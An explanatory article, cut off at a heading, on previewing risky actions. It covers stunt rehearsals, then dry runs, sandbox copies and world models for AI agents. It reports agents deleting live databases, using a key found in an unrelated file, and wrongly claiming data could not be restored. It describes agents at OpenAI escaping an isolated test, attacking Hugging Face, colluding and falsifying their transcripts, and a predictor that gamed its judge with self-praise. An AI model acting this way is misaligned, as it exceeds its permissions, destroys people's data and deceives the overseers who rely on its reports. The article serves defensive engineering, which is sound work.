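An animated performer can't get hurt, so stunt teams need physical tests before the live run, and they often work up to it in stages. The first may be an animation or a stuntvis that settles the moves, followed by a rehearsal with pads and boxes. For the action film *Interceptor*, the team then practised for months in a helicopter hangar, using a full-size mock-up of the cramped set, according to Netflix. On location, the crew may run the action with the dangerous element out of the way and add it in a later run. Each stage tests only the conditions it includes, so if the speed, distance or equipment changes afterwards, the team needs to go back a stage.

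The accidents below show what a rehearsal had covered and what it hadn't, but not how often this method fails, because successful stunts don't lead to court judgments.

Olivia Jackson's case is the best documented. On 5 September 2015, on a disused road near Pretoria, she had to ride a motorcycle towards a car carrying a camera on a long boom. The boom was meant to start just above the road and rise in time for her to pass underneath. The North Gauteng High Court's *Jackson v Road Accident Fund* (2020) describes three runs. In the first, a dry run, the boom stayed above head height throughout. In the second, it started low and rose in time. In the third, it rose too late, and the camera hit her in the face and shoulder.

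Jackson rode at a constant 70 km/h in the last two runs, as instructed. The driver of the camera car was supposed to use a marker beside the road to time his call of "boom up". On the third run he started much further back, so Jackson reached the marker long before he was in position, and he gave the call late. Nobody had told Jackson that the director had also asked for the boom to rise one second later than in the rehearsal, to make the shot more exciting.

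Two accident experts, one for each side, agreed from the footage that the boom probably rose at least three seconds later, relative to her position, than in the successful run. She was travelling at 70 km/h. If the car was coming the other way at 50 km/h, the gap between them was closing at 33 m/s, and a three-second delay used up 100 m. The director's extra second would account for only a third of that.

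A timing diagram using the new starting positions could have revealed the danger, as could another run with the boom held high. The successful rehearsal could not, because it had tested a different arrangement. Nobody had calculated a safe distance for either run. The experts thought that the driver could probably still have prevented the collision by abandoning the run when he saw that the motorcycle was at the marker and his own car was too far away. The court found him negligent and rejected the argument that Jackson had accepted the risk. She had assumed that the final run would be "a repeat of the rehearsal run when, clearly it was not". In 2020 the court held the Road Accident Fund, South Africa's public insurer for road injuries, fully liable, but she was still struggling to get the money four years later, according to Business Report's *RAF ducking and diving stuntwoman claim* (2024).

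A change after planning also contributed to an accident on *Fast and Furious 9*. In July 2019 the stunt performer Joe Watts was filming a fight when the line on his vest came loose, and he fell about 25 feet onto concrete, suffering a severe brain injury. The set and the sequence of the stunt had changed, but the production company hadn't extended the crash mats to match. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that the company's risk assessment had not considered that a rope or link might fail. Nobody had a system for double-checking the link, and its manufacturer forbade using it as safety equipment. The company pleaded guilty, and the court fined it £800,000, according to HSE's *Company fined as stunt performer sustains life-changing injuries* (2023).

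Ron Frankel says that Proof worked on the film for 26 months and previewed six sequences in more than 3,000 shots. Neither he nor HSE says whether the fight was among them. An animated line breaks only if the artist makes it break. If someone had asked to see the line fail at each point in the fight, a measured preview could have shown where Watts would land, and so where the mats had to be. It could not have shown that the link was unsuitable or loose, which had to be checked by inspection.

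When a preview is a physical test, it can itself cause harm. David Holmes, Daniel Radcliffe's stunt double in the *Harry Potter* films, broke his neck in January 2009 in what The Independent describes as a pre-production rehearsal. He was practising a stunt in which a wire jerks the performer backwards, and the coordinators had added weights to the pulley system to make the movement faster. According to Bustle's *A Harry Potter Set Accident Paralyzed Daniel Radcliffe’s Stunt Double*, Holmes remembers the previous day's rehearsal as "violent and fast", but they tried to go even faster and he hit a wall. The injury paralysed him from the chest down.

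Cedrec's *Harry Potter and the Working at Height Regulations* (2009) reported that February that HSE had closed part of the set and was investigating. This early report describes Holmes falling from a harness, so the fuller description rests mainly on his own memory. If he remembers correctly, the first day's rehearsal tested the rig, but only at that day's speed. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a performer who travels 20% faster hits the wall with 44% more energy. An animation would probably have made the faster version look better. Testing the altered rig with a dummy of Holmes's weight would have been a much safer way to find out where he would end up.

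In October 2021, Alec Baldwin was practising drawing a revolver for a coming shot in the film *Rust* when it fired a live round, killing the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins, and wounding the director, Joel Souza. The crew had believed the gun held no live ammunition. In 2024 a New Mexico jury convicted the film's armourer of involuntary manslaughter. A previs could have shown that the gun would point towards the camera and the people around it, which was reason enough to use a replica for the rehearsal. But to find the live round, someone had to take out the cartridges and check each one.

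## Dry runs and sandbox copies of real systems

Software is easier to rehearse than a stunt because a database, unlike a performer, can be copied. If copying is too much work, an engineer can have the tool list its changes without making them, or have a world model predict the result. These methods differ in how much effort they take and in what they leave out.

| Method | Cost | What it leaves out | When it suits |
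|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Usually seconds or minutes, if the tool has the mode | Values and errors that arise only during execution, and effects outside the tool | Changes made with one well-supported tool |
| Sandbox copy | Staff time to build and maintain it, plus storage and computing | Whatever the builder could not copy, such as other users and outside services | Scripts and long tasks whose effects nobody can list in advance |
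| World model | Expensive to train, cheap to use | Anything its training data did not cover, and its predictions can be wrong | Websites and services that nobody can copy or safely test |

Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for using world models where real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, such as on a live user account, where an agent in training could move money or do something irreversible. Yang points out that hand-written simulators often diverge from reality because their makers left something out. A world model instead learns from records of real actions, which somebody has to collect first. A company can usually test an agent more directly on a copy of its own database or file server.

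Many actions don't need a preview. An agent that only reads a file or looks up a record can't damage it, though reading can still expose a secret or use up a single-use link.

Other actions, such as editing a document that keeps its old versions, can rely on undo. But the undo has to cover every effect. If an agent sets the wrong price in an online shop, the owner can restore the old price in a second, but customers may already have ordered at the wrong one. Backups also have to be kept where the action can't change or delete them.

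Irreversible actions need the strongest preview. They include sending an email, transferring money, publishing private data and deleting the only copy of something. An engineer can sometimes make them reversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or moving files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. Otherwise, a dry run on the live system and a full run in a sandbox are both worth doing, since they tend to miss different problems.

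### What a dry run can show

Some of the best-documented dry runs are in tools that manage cloud systems. With HashiCorp's Terraform, an engineer writes a file describing the servers, databases and networks a company should have. The dry run, described in HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, reads the current state of the existing resources, compares it with the file, and lists the changes that would make them match. If someone has removed a database from the file, the list shows that Terraform will delete the actual database.

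Some entries in the list have no value yet. In a HashiCorp tutorial, Terraform generates a random name only when it applies the plan, so the plan shows "known after apply" in its place. The plan can show that Terraform will create a server with a certain start-up script, but not what the script will do.

Engineers can speed up planning by skipping the step that reads the current state. HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect, so anyone who reviews an agent's plan should check which options the agent used. A saved plan can also contain passwords in plain text, so it needs as much protection as the passwords themselves.

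Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of computers, has a dry run that is closer to real execution. The server fills in default values, merges the change with the existing object, applies the organisation's rules and checks the result. It stops just before saving and returns the object it would have saved. A request that breaks a rule fails in the preview too.

The Kubernetes documentation warns against relying on generated values in a dry run, such as random names, identifiers and network ports, because the live run will probably produce different ones. Terraform marks such values as unknown, but a Kubernetes dry run shows a definite name. If an agent copies that name into its next command, the command will refer to an object that doesn't exist.

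Organisations can add their own checks to the Kubernetes server, and some of these checks change other systems. Kubernetes rejects a dry run that would trigger such a check, unless the check's developers have declared it safe for dry runs. The promise that a dry run changes nothing therefore depends partly on those developers being right.

Permissions are a bigger problem for anyone supervising an agent. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent that can preview a deletion can also carry it out. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, likewise requires write access for its preview. One solution is to give the permission to a separate program that takes the agent's requests and forwards only dry runs.

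Amazon Web Services (AWS) CloudFormation offers a preview called a change set. An engineer submits a new version of the system's description, and CloudFormation shows which resources it would add, modify or delete. Nothing changes until the engineer executes the set, so they can create several and compare them. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set doesn't guarantee a successful update. CloudFormation checks in advance for common problems, such as syntax errors, name conflicts and exceeded quotas. An update can still fail halfway through because of conditions that arise only while it runs, and the change set doesn't show what the system would look like if it did.

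Azure's preview, known as what-if, can produce false alarms and missed hazards. Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* explains that the preview may list a property as deleted when it won't change, because Azure sets the property automatically and the engineer's file doesn't include it. What-if also can't determine a value that the file looks up from another resource, so it reports a change every time. A reviewer who sees these false alarms every day may start to overlook real deletions.

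The missed hazards come from parts of a deployment that what-if doesn't analyse. A large deployment can nest many templates, or description files, inside one another. What-if stops expanding them after 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, and labels the remaining resources "Ignore", the same label it uses for resources that the deployment won't touch. A reviewer of a large deployment therefore has to treat "Ignore" as "unknown". What-if can also skip a whole module if it can't work out the module's contents in advance. Recent versions of the command-line tools report this, but older ones skip the module silently.

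These tools preview changes to a described system, but agents often issue one command at a time. *Gaining Confidence with Az CLI and Az PowerShell* (stevenbucher, Microsoft, November 2025) announced a what-if feature for individual Azure commands. The feature covers only Azure, so a script that changes a server, edits a local file and sends an email would need three previews, and the email program may not offer one.

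### How to build and use a sandbox copy

A sandbox copy can run the whole script. The engineer starts with a snapshot, which records the system's state at a single moment. An ordinary copy of a busy database might take an hour and could include a payment for an order placed after the copying began. A snapshot avoids this within one database. If the system also keeps files somewhere else, the engineer has to snapshot the database and the files at the same moment or briefly stop changes to both.

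Copying everything would be slow and expensive, so many systems use copy-on-write. At first the copy contains only references to the original data. When the agent changes something in the copy, the system writes the new version to a separate place and leaves the original unchanged. If a database holds 500 GB and the agent's task changes 2 GB, the copy needs about 2 GB of extra storage. Some database services call these copies branches, and an engineer can create one in seconds for each task.

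The same method works for files. *Try* uses it for its private view, where a marker hides each file that a script deletes.

Next, the engineer isolates the copy by giving it its own passwords and access keys and blocking all network connections except those the task requires. Before the agent starts, the engineer should try to reach the live database from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails, because an untested sandbox may not actually be isolated.

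The agent or script then runs the action in the sandbox. If the live run will use a stored command, the sandbox run should use exactly that command and the same tool versions. If the agent will work out the steps again in the live run, one successful rehearsal is weaker evidence that the live run will succeed.

Afterwards, the engineer compares the copy with the snapshot. The comparison should cover everything, including permissions and scheduled jobs, because checking only the files or records that the agent meant to change would miss accidental damage. Some differences have other causes, such as a nightly job that deletes old logs. Running a second copy without the agent's action helps to identify these differences.

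Finally, the engineer discards the copy. Keeping it would add cost and privacy risk, because a copy of live customer data needs the same protection as the original. Reusing it would also start the next preview with the last agent's changes already in place.

### What the copy usually lacks

The copy can't safely contain the live system's passwords and access keys, but replacing them can change what the agent is able to do. If the live account can delete invoices and the sandbox account can't, the preview will stop at an error where the live run would delete them. The engineer should give the sandbox account the same permissions over the copy that the agent will have over the original.

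To save money or protect privacy, a team may copy only a sample of the data. Suppose 20 customers out of 100,000 have an unusual type of account that a script deletes by mistake. A random 1% sample has an 82% chance of containing none of them (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), so the preview will probably miss the problem even though it uses real records.

The size of the sandbox copy also matters. A script that updates 10,000 records per second takes five seconds on a sample of 50,000 records. At the same speed, it takes about 83 minutes on 50 million, and if the database locks the records while the script runs, customers can't change their orders during that time.

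A full copy of a database is as large as the original, but it has no customers using it. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a planned service from Prisma, which makes database tools. The service will duplicate a customer's live database and test a migration, a change to the database's structure, on the duplicate. Madden says customers will know "with certainty" whether the migration is safe to deploy. That claim is too strong, because the duplicate can show that the migration works on the real data but not what happens when hundreds of people are using the database at once.

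Outside services are the hardest part to copy because other companies run them, so engineers usually replace them with stand-ins. An email stand-in accepts each message like a real mail server but stores it instead of delivering it. An engineer might then see that the agent was about to email 4,000 customers instead of the four it was supposed to contact. For payments, many card processors provide a test mode with fake card numbers, including some that always work and some that are always declined.

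Stand-ins are often more reliable than the systems they replace. A real payment service may take the customer's money and then fail to confirm it because the connection drops. An agent that tries again could charge the customer twice. If the stand-in always replies immediately, the preview never includes this situation. A better stand-in would sometimes drop a reply and record each charge, so that the double payment appears in the comparison.

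A replica of a website can mislead in the same way when its back end, the part that stores data and applies the rules, is only an approximation. Suppose an agent corrects the delivery address on an order by cancelling the order and placing it again. In the replica, cancelling only changes the order's status, and the new order goes through. In the real shop, cancelling also returns the item to stock, where another customer buys the last one before the agent can reorder it. The pages may look identical in both, so a reviewer watching a recording of the preview has no reason to suspect a difference.

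### A deletion that is safe only in the copy

Suppose an agent has to free some space on a company's server and writes this command:

`find "$TEMP_DIR" -type f -mtime +30 -delete`

The command searches the folder named in the setting TEMP_DIR and deletes every file unchanged for more than 30 days. In the sandbox, TEMP_DIR is /srv/app/tmp. The command deletes 1,200 old temporary files, the comparison shows no other losses, and the company's website still works.

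On the live server, an administrator ran out of space and changed TEMP_DIR to /srv/shared, a larger disk that also holds signed contracts, so the same command deletes 40,000 contracts along with the temporary files.

The preview failed because the sandbox had its own settings file, even though its copy of the contracts was accurate and the command worked as intended. The separate file was justified because the live one also contained the password for the live database. Isolating a copy always means changing some settings, and each change can contribute to the fidelity gap.

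The engineer can reduce the risk by replacing only the settings that connect to live systems and keeping the folder paths the same. A program can list the settings that still differ, and a person can check whether the action uses any of them. The engineer should also check that the copied files kept their original dates. If copying reset the dates, every file would look new and the command would delete nothing in the preview.

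A dry run on the live server would have caught this mistake. With "-print" in place of "-delete", *find* lists the files instead of deleting them, and because the command reads the live setting, the list includes the contracts. The list wouldn't show whether the website needs one of the temporary files, which is a reason to also run the command in the sandbox.

### When a preview reaches the live system

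A preview can also cause damage itself if a setting is wrong. Older versions of Prisma plan some migrations by replaying earlier changes in a disposable "shadow database". Madden explains that Prisma wipes this database at the start of every run without asking. On some hosting services, the user has to enter the shadow database's address by hand, so entering a real database's address by mistake could erase its data.

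In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database of a developer's personal project when it ran a Prisma command using the live database's address. The command was supposed to compare two versions of the database's structure, but Prisma deleted all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, which is based on the developer's report. The developer had given the agent access to the live system and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. A reviewer who looked only at the command's purpose could easily have approved it.

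Prisma 8 removes this danger by calculating migrations from two written descriptions of the database, without connecting to any database. But this calculation can't detect problems in the data. For example, a migration that requires every customer to have a different email address will fail if two customers share one, and the only way to find the duplicate beforehand is to check the real data or a copy of it.

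The best-known case of an agent crossing from test to live data happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production (live) database. He called this unacceptable and said it should never be possible.

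Vanlightly recounts that the agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. An agent's word is therefore poor evidence of whether an action can be undone, and it is better to test this in advance.

Masad told users that Replit had started automatically separating test and live databases that weekend and was also working on staging environments, where developers can try out a new version before release (post quoted in The Stack). Replit says a published application now gets its own live database, so an agent that wipes the test database no longer wipes the customers' data too.

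However, separation has made the test database a less exact copy. Since December 2025, Replit has run test databases on its own infrastructure, while live ones run on a service called Neon. Replit notes that copying a database can leave out triggers, pieces of code that run automatically when a record changes. Suppose a live database has a trigger that deletes a customer's invoices along with the customer. Without the trigger, a preview of deleting a customer would leave the invoices in place. Separation is still well worth it, but the engineer should check what the copying leaves out.

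A separate test database doesn't protect the live one if the agent can find a key to the live one. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment for the company PocketOS when it had a problem with its credentials. According to the founder's account in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026), the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live data. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* explains that the deletion also erased the backups, because the hosting service kept them on the same storage volume.

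The deletion took nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes another 2026 case, in which Claude Code allegedly erased 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Nobody can review actions and intervene at that speed, so the check has to happen before the actions run. Film and television companies face the same risk. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a live server that reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season.

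In these cases, people had left the agent a way to reach live data, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI made their own way out of a test. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, in what OpenAI (2026) describes as a "highly isolated environment". The agents had no direct internet access, but they could connect to an internal service for installing software, and they found a way through it. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took test solutions from its live database.

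OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had unintentionally been given impossible tasks.

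This was an extreme test because OpenAI had chosen models with strong hacking skills and switched off safeguards that normally restrict them. The incident therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would try to escape, but it does show that a rehearsal is safe only if the agent can't break out of the sandbox. An engineer who would never let an agent attack a real company might allow it in a sandbox because they assume nothing there is real. If the isolation fails, the agent can act on real systems without anyone's approval.

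The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A transcript written inside the sandbox is therefore weak evidence of what happened there. The engineer should run the before-and-after comparison outside the sandbox, and keep the snapshot and the network logs where the agent can't change them.

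## Language models that predict what an action will do

A world model takes a description of the system and a proposed action, then predicts what the system will return. The prediction might be the text on the screen after a command, or a description of the next page after a click on a website. Because nothing executes, an agent can't break out of a prediction as it can from a faulty sandbox.

A sandbox is usually the better preview if an engineer can build one. But a company that orders from an online supplier doesn't have the code or data to copy the supplier's website. The company's own internal systems may be just as hard to rebuild. Long, Chen and colleagues point out in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) that a replica may need code, data or infrastructure that is no longer available.

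An agent that practises on live websites can run into slow pages, request limits, and sites that block automated visitors (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, *WebWorld*, 2026). A live site also shows the outcome only after the agent has acted, which the survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists as a drawback.

### How an agent uses predictions

An agent that plans with a world model repeats the same loop before each action:

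1. The agent observes the current state, or as much of it as the system shows, such as the text of a web page.
2. It proposes several actions, for example clicking "Cancel order" or "Edit address".
3. The world model predicts the result of each one.
4. A language model scores each predicted result by how far it advances the task.
5. The agent executes the action with the best score, observes the real result and starts again.

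Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, write the choice as a formula, which in simplified form is

chosen action = the proposed action with the highest score(predicted result, goal)

If the designer scores actions only on task progress, the agent may choose one with a harmful side effect, even if the world model predicted that effect. A safety check has to score harm separately, as predictive guardrails do.

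A one-step prediction covers only the immediate result of an action. In a multi-step rollout, the world model predicts the first result, a model chooses the next action as if that result were real, and the world model predicts again. In the earlier example, an agent corrects an address by cancelling the order and placing it again. A one-step prediction shows only a page confirming the cancellation. A rollout also covers the second order, so it could show that the item might sell out in between, provided the world model accounts for other customers buying it.

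Mistakes can accumulate over longer rollouts. If each prediction is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a 20-step rollout is entirely right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The loop limits this problem because the agent executes only the first action and then looks at the real result, but this doesn't help if the first action is irreversible.

Mei and colleagues tested three models on short and long predictions. Asked which of two screens would follow an action, the models were right in 77% to 86% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Only 50% to 65% of the plans they wrote for whole tasks agreed with the procedure in a tutorial. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and the models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

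Rollouts also take a lot of computation. With four proposed actions and five steps each, a world model may have to make 20 predictions before the agent acts. To reduce the computation, Mei and colleagues have the model write each rollout all at once, and the agent proposes several actions only when it is unsure.

Some agents plan the whole task from predicted replies instead of making repeated observations. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) compared such planners with an agent that acted directly, on 24 tasks that required tools from several services. All of the planners' tool calls ran without an error, compared with 78% of the direct agent's. But the direct agent could see what had gone wrong and try again, and it scored 47 out of 100 for fulfilling the task, while the planners scored between 31 and 39. One planner also processed about six times as much text.

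### From ToolEmu to trained world models

ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, looked for dangerous behaviour in agents by using a language model to simulate their tools, so nobody had to build them. When the agent asked to make a bank transfer, for example, GPT-4 read the description of the banking tool and wrote a plausible reply. Another language model then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had done something harmful. The first version had 36 tools and 144 test cases.

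Human reviewers found that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be valid in the real world, so nearly a third were false alarms. This figure doesn't measure how many hazards ToolEmu missed.

WebDreamer (Gu and colleagues, 2024) used predictions to choose actions on websites. For each possible click, a general-purpose language model described in words what would happen, then scored the description. The agent compared the scores before clicking.

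Both systems relied on models that had learned about websites and tools from general text. Developers have since trained models specifically to predict the results of actions. For WebWorld, Xiao and colleagues collected more than a million records of web interactions, while earlier web world models had used between about 4,000 and 70,000. The records came from programs that clicked at random on hundreds of thousands of pages, and from agents that explored other sites or carried out set tasks. The model learned to predict the next page, mostly as a text outline of its buttons, links and fields. Many earlier models used only the latest page, but WebWorld can follow a session for more than 30 steps. Agents that looked ahead using WebWorld's predictions did better than those that used GPT-5's.

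How the training data was selected may matter to anyone who wants to use such a model as a safety check. Xiao and colleagues removed interactions that caused no visible change, often because a page had failed to load, and kept only the successful attempts at set tasks. This makes training more efficient, but a model that rarely sees a click fail may learn to predict that clicks will work.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a broader model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The model covers seven kinds of system: tool services, web search, command-line terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The team first trained it on more than ten million recorded sessions, then on about 7,000 examples with written reasoning. In the last stage, the team rewarded the model for good predictions, relying mostly on another language model's ratings.

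The reasoning can be detailed. In one case, the model had to predict the result of a command that fetched data from a local web server and passed it to a formatting program. The model worked out that the software needed to run the server was missing, so the server had never started. The fetch would therefore fail silently, and the formatting program would receive nothing and report a particular error.

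But during training, the model also learned to insert self-praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the judging model gave it higher scores. The team countered this with automatic checks and stricter judging. This mistake is especially harmful in a preview, because a false report of success hides the problem the reviewer is looking for.

To test the model, the team recorded real sessions and compared 2,170 predicted replies with the real ones. The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored highest, with 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. A language model scored each prediction on five qualities, including format and factual accuracy, so these scores are not percentages of correct predictions. Web search was the hardest to predict, with a best score of 37.8, because a model doesn't have access to a search engine's current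 results.

When the model had no way to know something, a plausible guess is enough to score well. For example, if a command lists a folder that existed before the session, the predicted list only has to look plausible. This is a fair test of the model, but it makes the score less useful for safety. In the earlier example of a clean-up command that deletes 40,000 contracts, a plausible list of old temporary files would have scored well.

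The team also ran stricter tests with automatic checks, in which its larger model came fourth, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models. Some of these tests checked whether a later reply reflected an earlier change, and in terminal sessions the best model passed only 56% of them. Long and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simple example, in which deleting report.txt may print nothing, but a later attempt to open the file has to produce an error.

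### EnvSimBench: predictions compared with real execution

A safety check has to get the resulting state right as well as produce a plausible reply. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured both in *EnvSimBench*. They executed 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds, and recorded each reply and the state before and after the call.

Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to predict the same results. Each model received the complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state. A program applied the listed changes to the old state and checked whether the result was identical to the real new state.

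The models predicted the state correctly in 97% to 100% of cases when the call changed nothing, depending on the group of samples, but in only 10% to 23% when it changed something. The high score is weak evidence of skill, because a model that always predicted "no change" would get 100% on those cases. Many of the models wrongly predicted no change when the call made five or more changes.

Liu and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,300 samples, 100 for each number of changes from zero to twelve. The table gives the lowest and highest share of correct states among the seven models.

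| Changes to the state | 400-sample test | 1,300-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 6–50% | 6–24% |

Accuracy rises again at seven changes because many of those calls repeat one simple change. To block out ten days in a rental calendar, for instance, a model only has to write the same entry for ten dates. Calls that change several different things are much harder to predict.

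One such call checked a one-time login code and changed five fields. Six of the seven models predicted the correct reply, but none predicted the correct state. Three of the six failed to mark the user as verified. Qwen3.5 came closest, predicting four fields correctly and missing the fifth, a recorded time, by 34 seconds. GPT-5.4 listed no changes.

A model can predict a tool's reply correctly but get the resulting state wrong, because the reply is often a short message that appears in the tool's code. To predict the state, the model has to follow the code line by line and track every change. For example, it may predict that a tool for returning equipment replies with a confirmation, but miss that the tool also adds an entry to a log. When a call made three or more changes and created something new, 68% to 79% of the wrong predictions left out the new item. Catching side effects like these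 is a main reason for making a preview.

An agent that sees only the predicted reply can't detect when the reply is right but the predicted changes are wrong. Liu and colleagues report that for four of the models, the reply was correct in 50% to 64% of the wrong predictions involving three or more changes. Their breakdown of calls with three to six changes gives figures from 23% to 90%, most of them above 64%, so the overall share may be higher than they state. A reviewer should ask for the predicted changes as well as the reply.

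Some wrong predictions would cause false alarms. When a tool added three wildlife sightings to a database, four models predicted that it would reject them. Three of the models said that latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid, and the other said that the sightings were duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Neither objection had any basis in the tool's code. DeepSeek-V3.2 also predicted that a task was "already completed", although the state it had just received listed the task as in progress.

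The exact comparison makes the models look worse than they would in some practical uses. A time that is 34 seconds off counts as a failure, just like a missed deletion. But times and other values created during execution appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so most of those failures had some other cause. Exact comparison also distorted the results for replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the replies to failed calls, mainly because it gave the error message without the surrounding format.

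The original test also had only four to six samples for some numbers of changes, so one answer could move the result by 17 to 25 percentage points. The larger test removes most of that uncertainty and shows the same broad decline.

In the main test, the models answered without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. With reasoning switched on, they still predicted only 19% to 25% of the changed states correctly, even though reasoning should help with following code step by step. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, while the others gained less than three percentage points or nothing.

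Newer models may do better, but the available results measure how well they predict replies, not states. Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four parts of the Qwen team's benchmark, using the same judging model. Without extra help, it scored within three points of the older GPT-5.4 on each part. It did well on three other simulated systems, scoring 77 to 89 out of 100, but EnvSimBench shows that a good reply is weak evidence of a correct state.

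### What a command's text can't reveal

Training can't enable a world model to predict details that depend on information it doesn't have, such as the exact time a command will run or the random numbers and identifiers it will generate. Two programs that run at once may also finish in either order, but a world model normally predicts only one. These differences are harmless if the value is only a label, but they matter if the script bases a decision on them, for example by deleting the older of two files.

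A program's running time can be just as hard to predict. For some programs, the only way to find out is to run them. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a short calculation whose answer a model may well remember from its training. On a real machine, the program was still running after an hour. A preview might show the correct answer without indicating that the program would tie up the machine.

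An action's result can depend on facts that only the owner of an outside service knows, such as whether an item is still in stock or a bank will refuse a payment. The world model can predict a typical reply, but the actual reply may differ. Software also changes after a model's training ends, so the model may be unable to predict what a new option does.

Unknown settings can be the most dangerous gap, as in the earlier example of the deleted contracts. Imgrund and colleagues describe a similar mistake with a script that cleans up a project folder. The world model's prediction depended on a setting containing the folder's location, which it normally does on GitHub's automated build service. On the real machine the setting was empty, so the script deleted system programs. The usual value would have been a reasonable prediction for a model trained on thousands of similar scripts.

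These mistakes need no ill intent, but Imgrund and colleagues also show that an attacker can deliberately mislead such predictors.

When a world model can't work out a value, it should mark the value as unknown, as Terraform's plan does, because a reviewer can't tell a confident guess from a fact. If a deletion depends on an unknown setting, the engineer can look it up on the live system before anyone relies on the prediction.

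### Ways to improve the predictions

The most direct remedy is to give the world model the actual state and the tool's code. This would have exposed the empty setting in the clean-up script. The Qwen team found that its simulator was much less useful for training agents when it lacked a detailed starting state. But the models in EnvSimBench had both the state and the code and still predicted most changes incorrectly. An engineer who has both can often run the code in a sandbox instead, which gives a better answer. Engineers usually have neither for another company's website.

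Documentation is easier to obtain. R-WoM searches for tutorials about the software, ranks them by relevance and gives the most relevant to the world model before it predicts. Suppose an agent has to insert a screenshot at the cursor in a document. Without a tutorial, it may click elsewhere and lose the position. From a tutorial, it can learn to use the "Insert Image" command, which leaves the cursor in place.

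With a suitable tutorial, the share of plans that agreed with the reference procedure rose from 50–65% to 85–95%. That test was generous because the reference procedures also came from tutorials, so results on actual tasks are better evidence. On parts of two standard benchmarks, Mei and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 23.4% for desktop tasks and 16.3% for web tasks. A tutorial can cover what a button normally does, but not what a particular customer's account contains.

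Records of past sessions can fill in some of those local details. Trace2Env, a system by Long and colleagues, turns these records into a reference with examples of real replies and rules about how the simulated system behaves. During a rollout, it also keeps a separate list of what is currently true, such as which files the agent has deleted. A program checks each proposed change against the rules before adding it to the list. Trace2Env treats anything missing from the list as unknown instead of assuming that it doesn't exist.

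A file that existed in an old session may not exist now, so Trace2Env sometimes uses an old reply only as a guide to the format. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the world model, the method raised the average score for predicted replies from 69.5 to 75.9 out of 100 across seven systems. For terminal commands, it raised the score from 55.8 to 65.4 using 20 recorded sessions. In the terminal test, real examples helped by themselves, but rules drawn from the records didn't. The method can't predict behaviour that the records don't show, and a plan that works in a simulated system may fail in the real one.

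A company with enough examples can also train its own predictor. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on 6,230 tool calls from environments that weren't in the test. It predicted 45.3% of all the states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models. It would also cost far less to run. For calls that changed something, its results imply an accuracy of about 27%.

When Liu and colleagues trained a version only on calls that changed the state, it got every reply wrong for calls that failed or changed nothing, typically predicting success where the real tool returned an error. A company that trains a predictor from its own logs should therefore keep the actions that failed or changed nothing.

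Specialised training helped most with simple calls. The mixed-data model predicted the state correctly in 80% of calls that made one change, but in only 2% of calls that made five. An engineer could reasonably use it to compare ways of updating a single field. For a script that changes several records at once, a sandbox is worth the extra work if one can be built.

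## How to measure whether a preview predicts the live outcome

Liu and colleagues could measure how often their models were wrong because they had executed every tool call and recorded the real result. An engineer can test any preview the same way, by running the same actions both in the preview and for real, then comparing the results. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for film previews, but robotics researchers have compared simulated and real runs for years.

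### How to run a paired test

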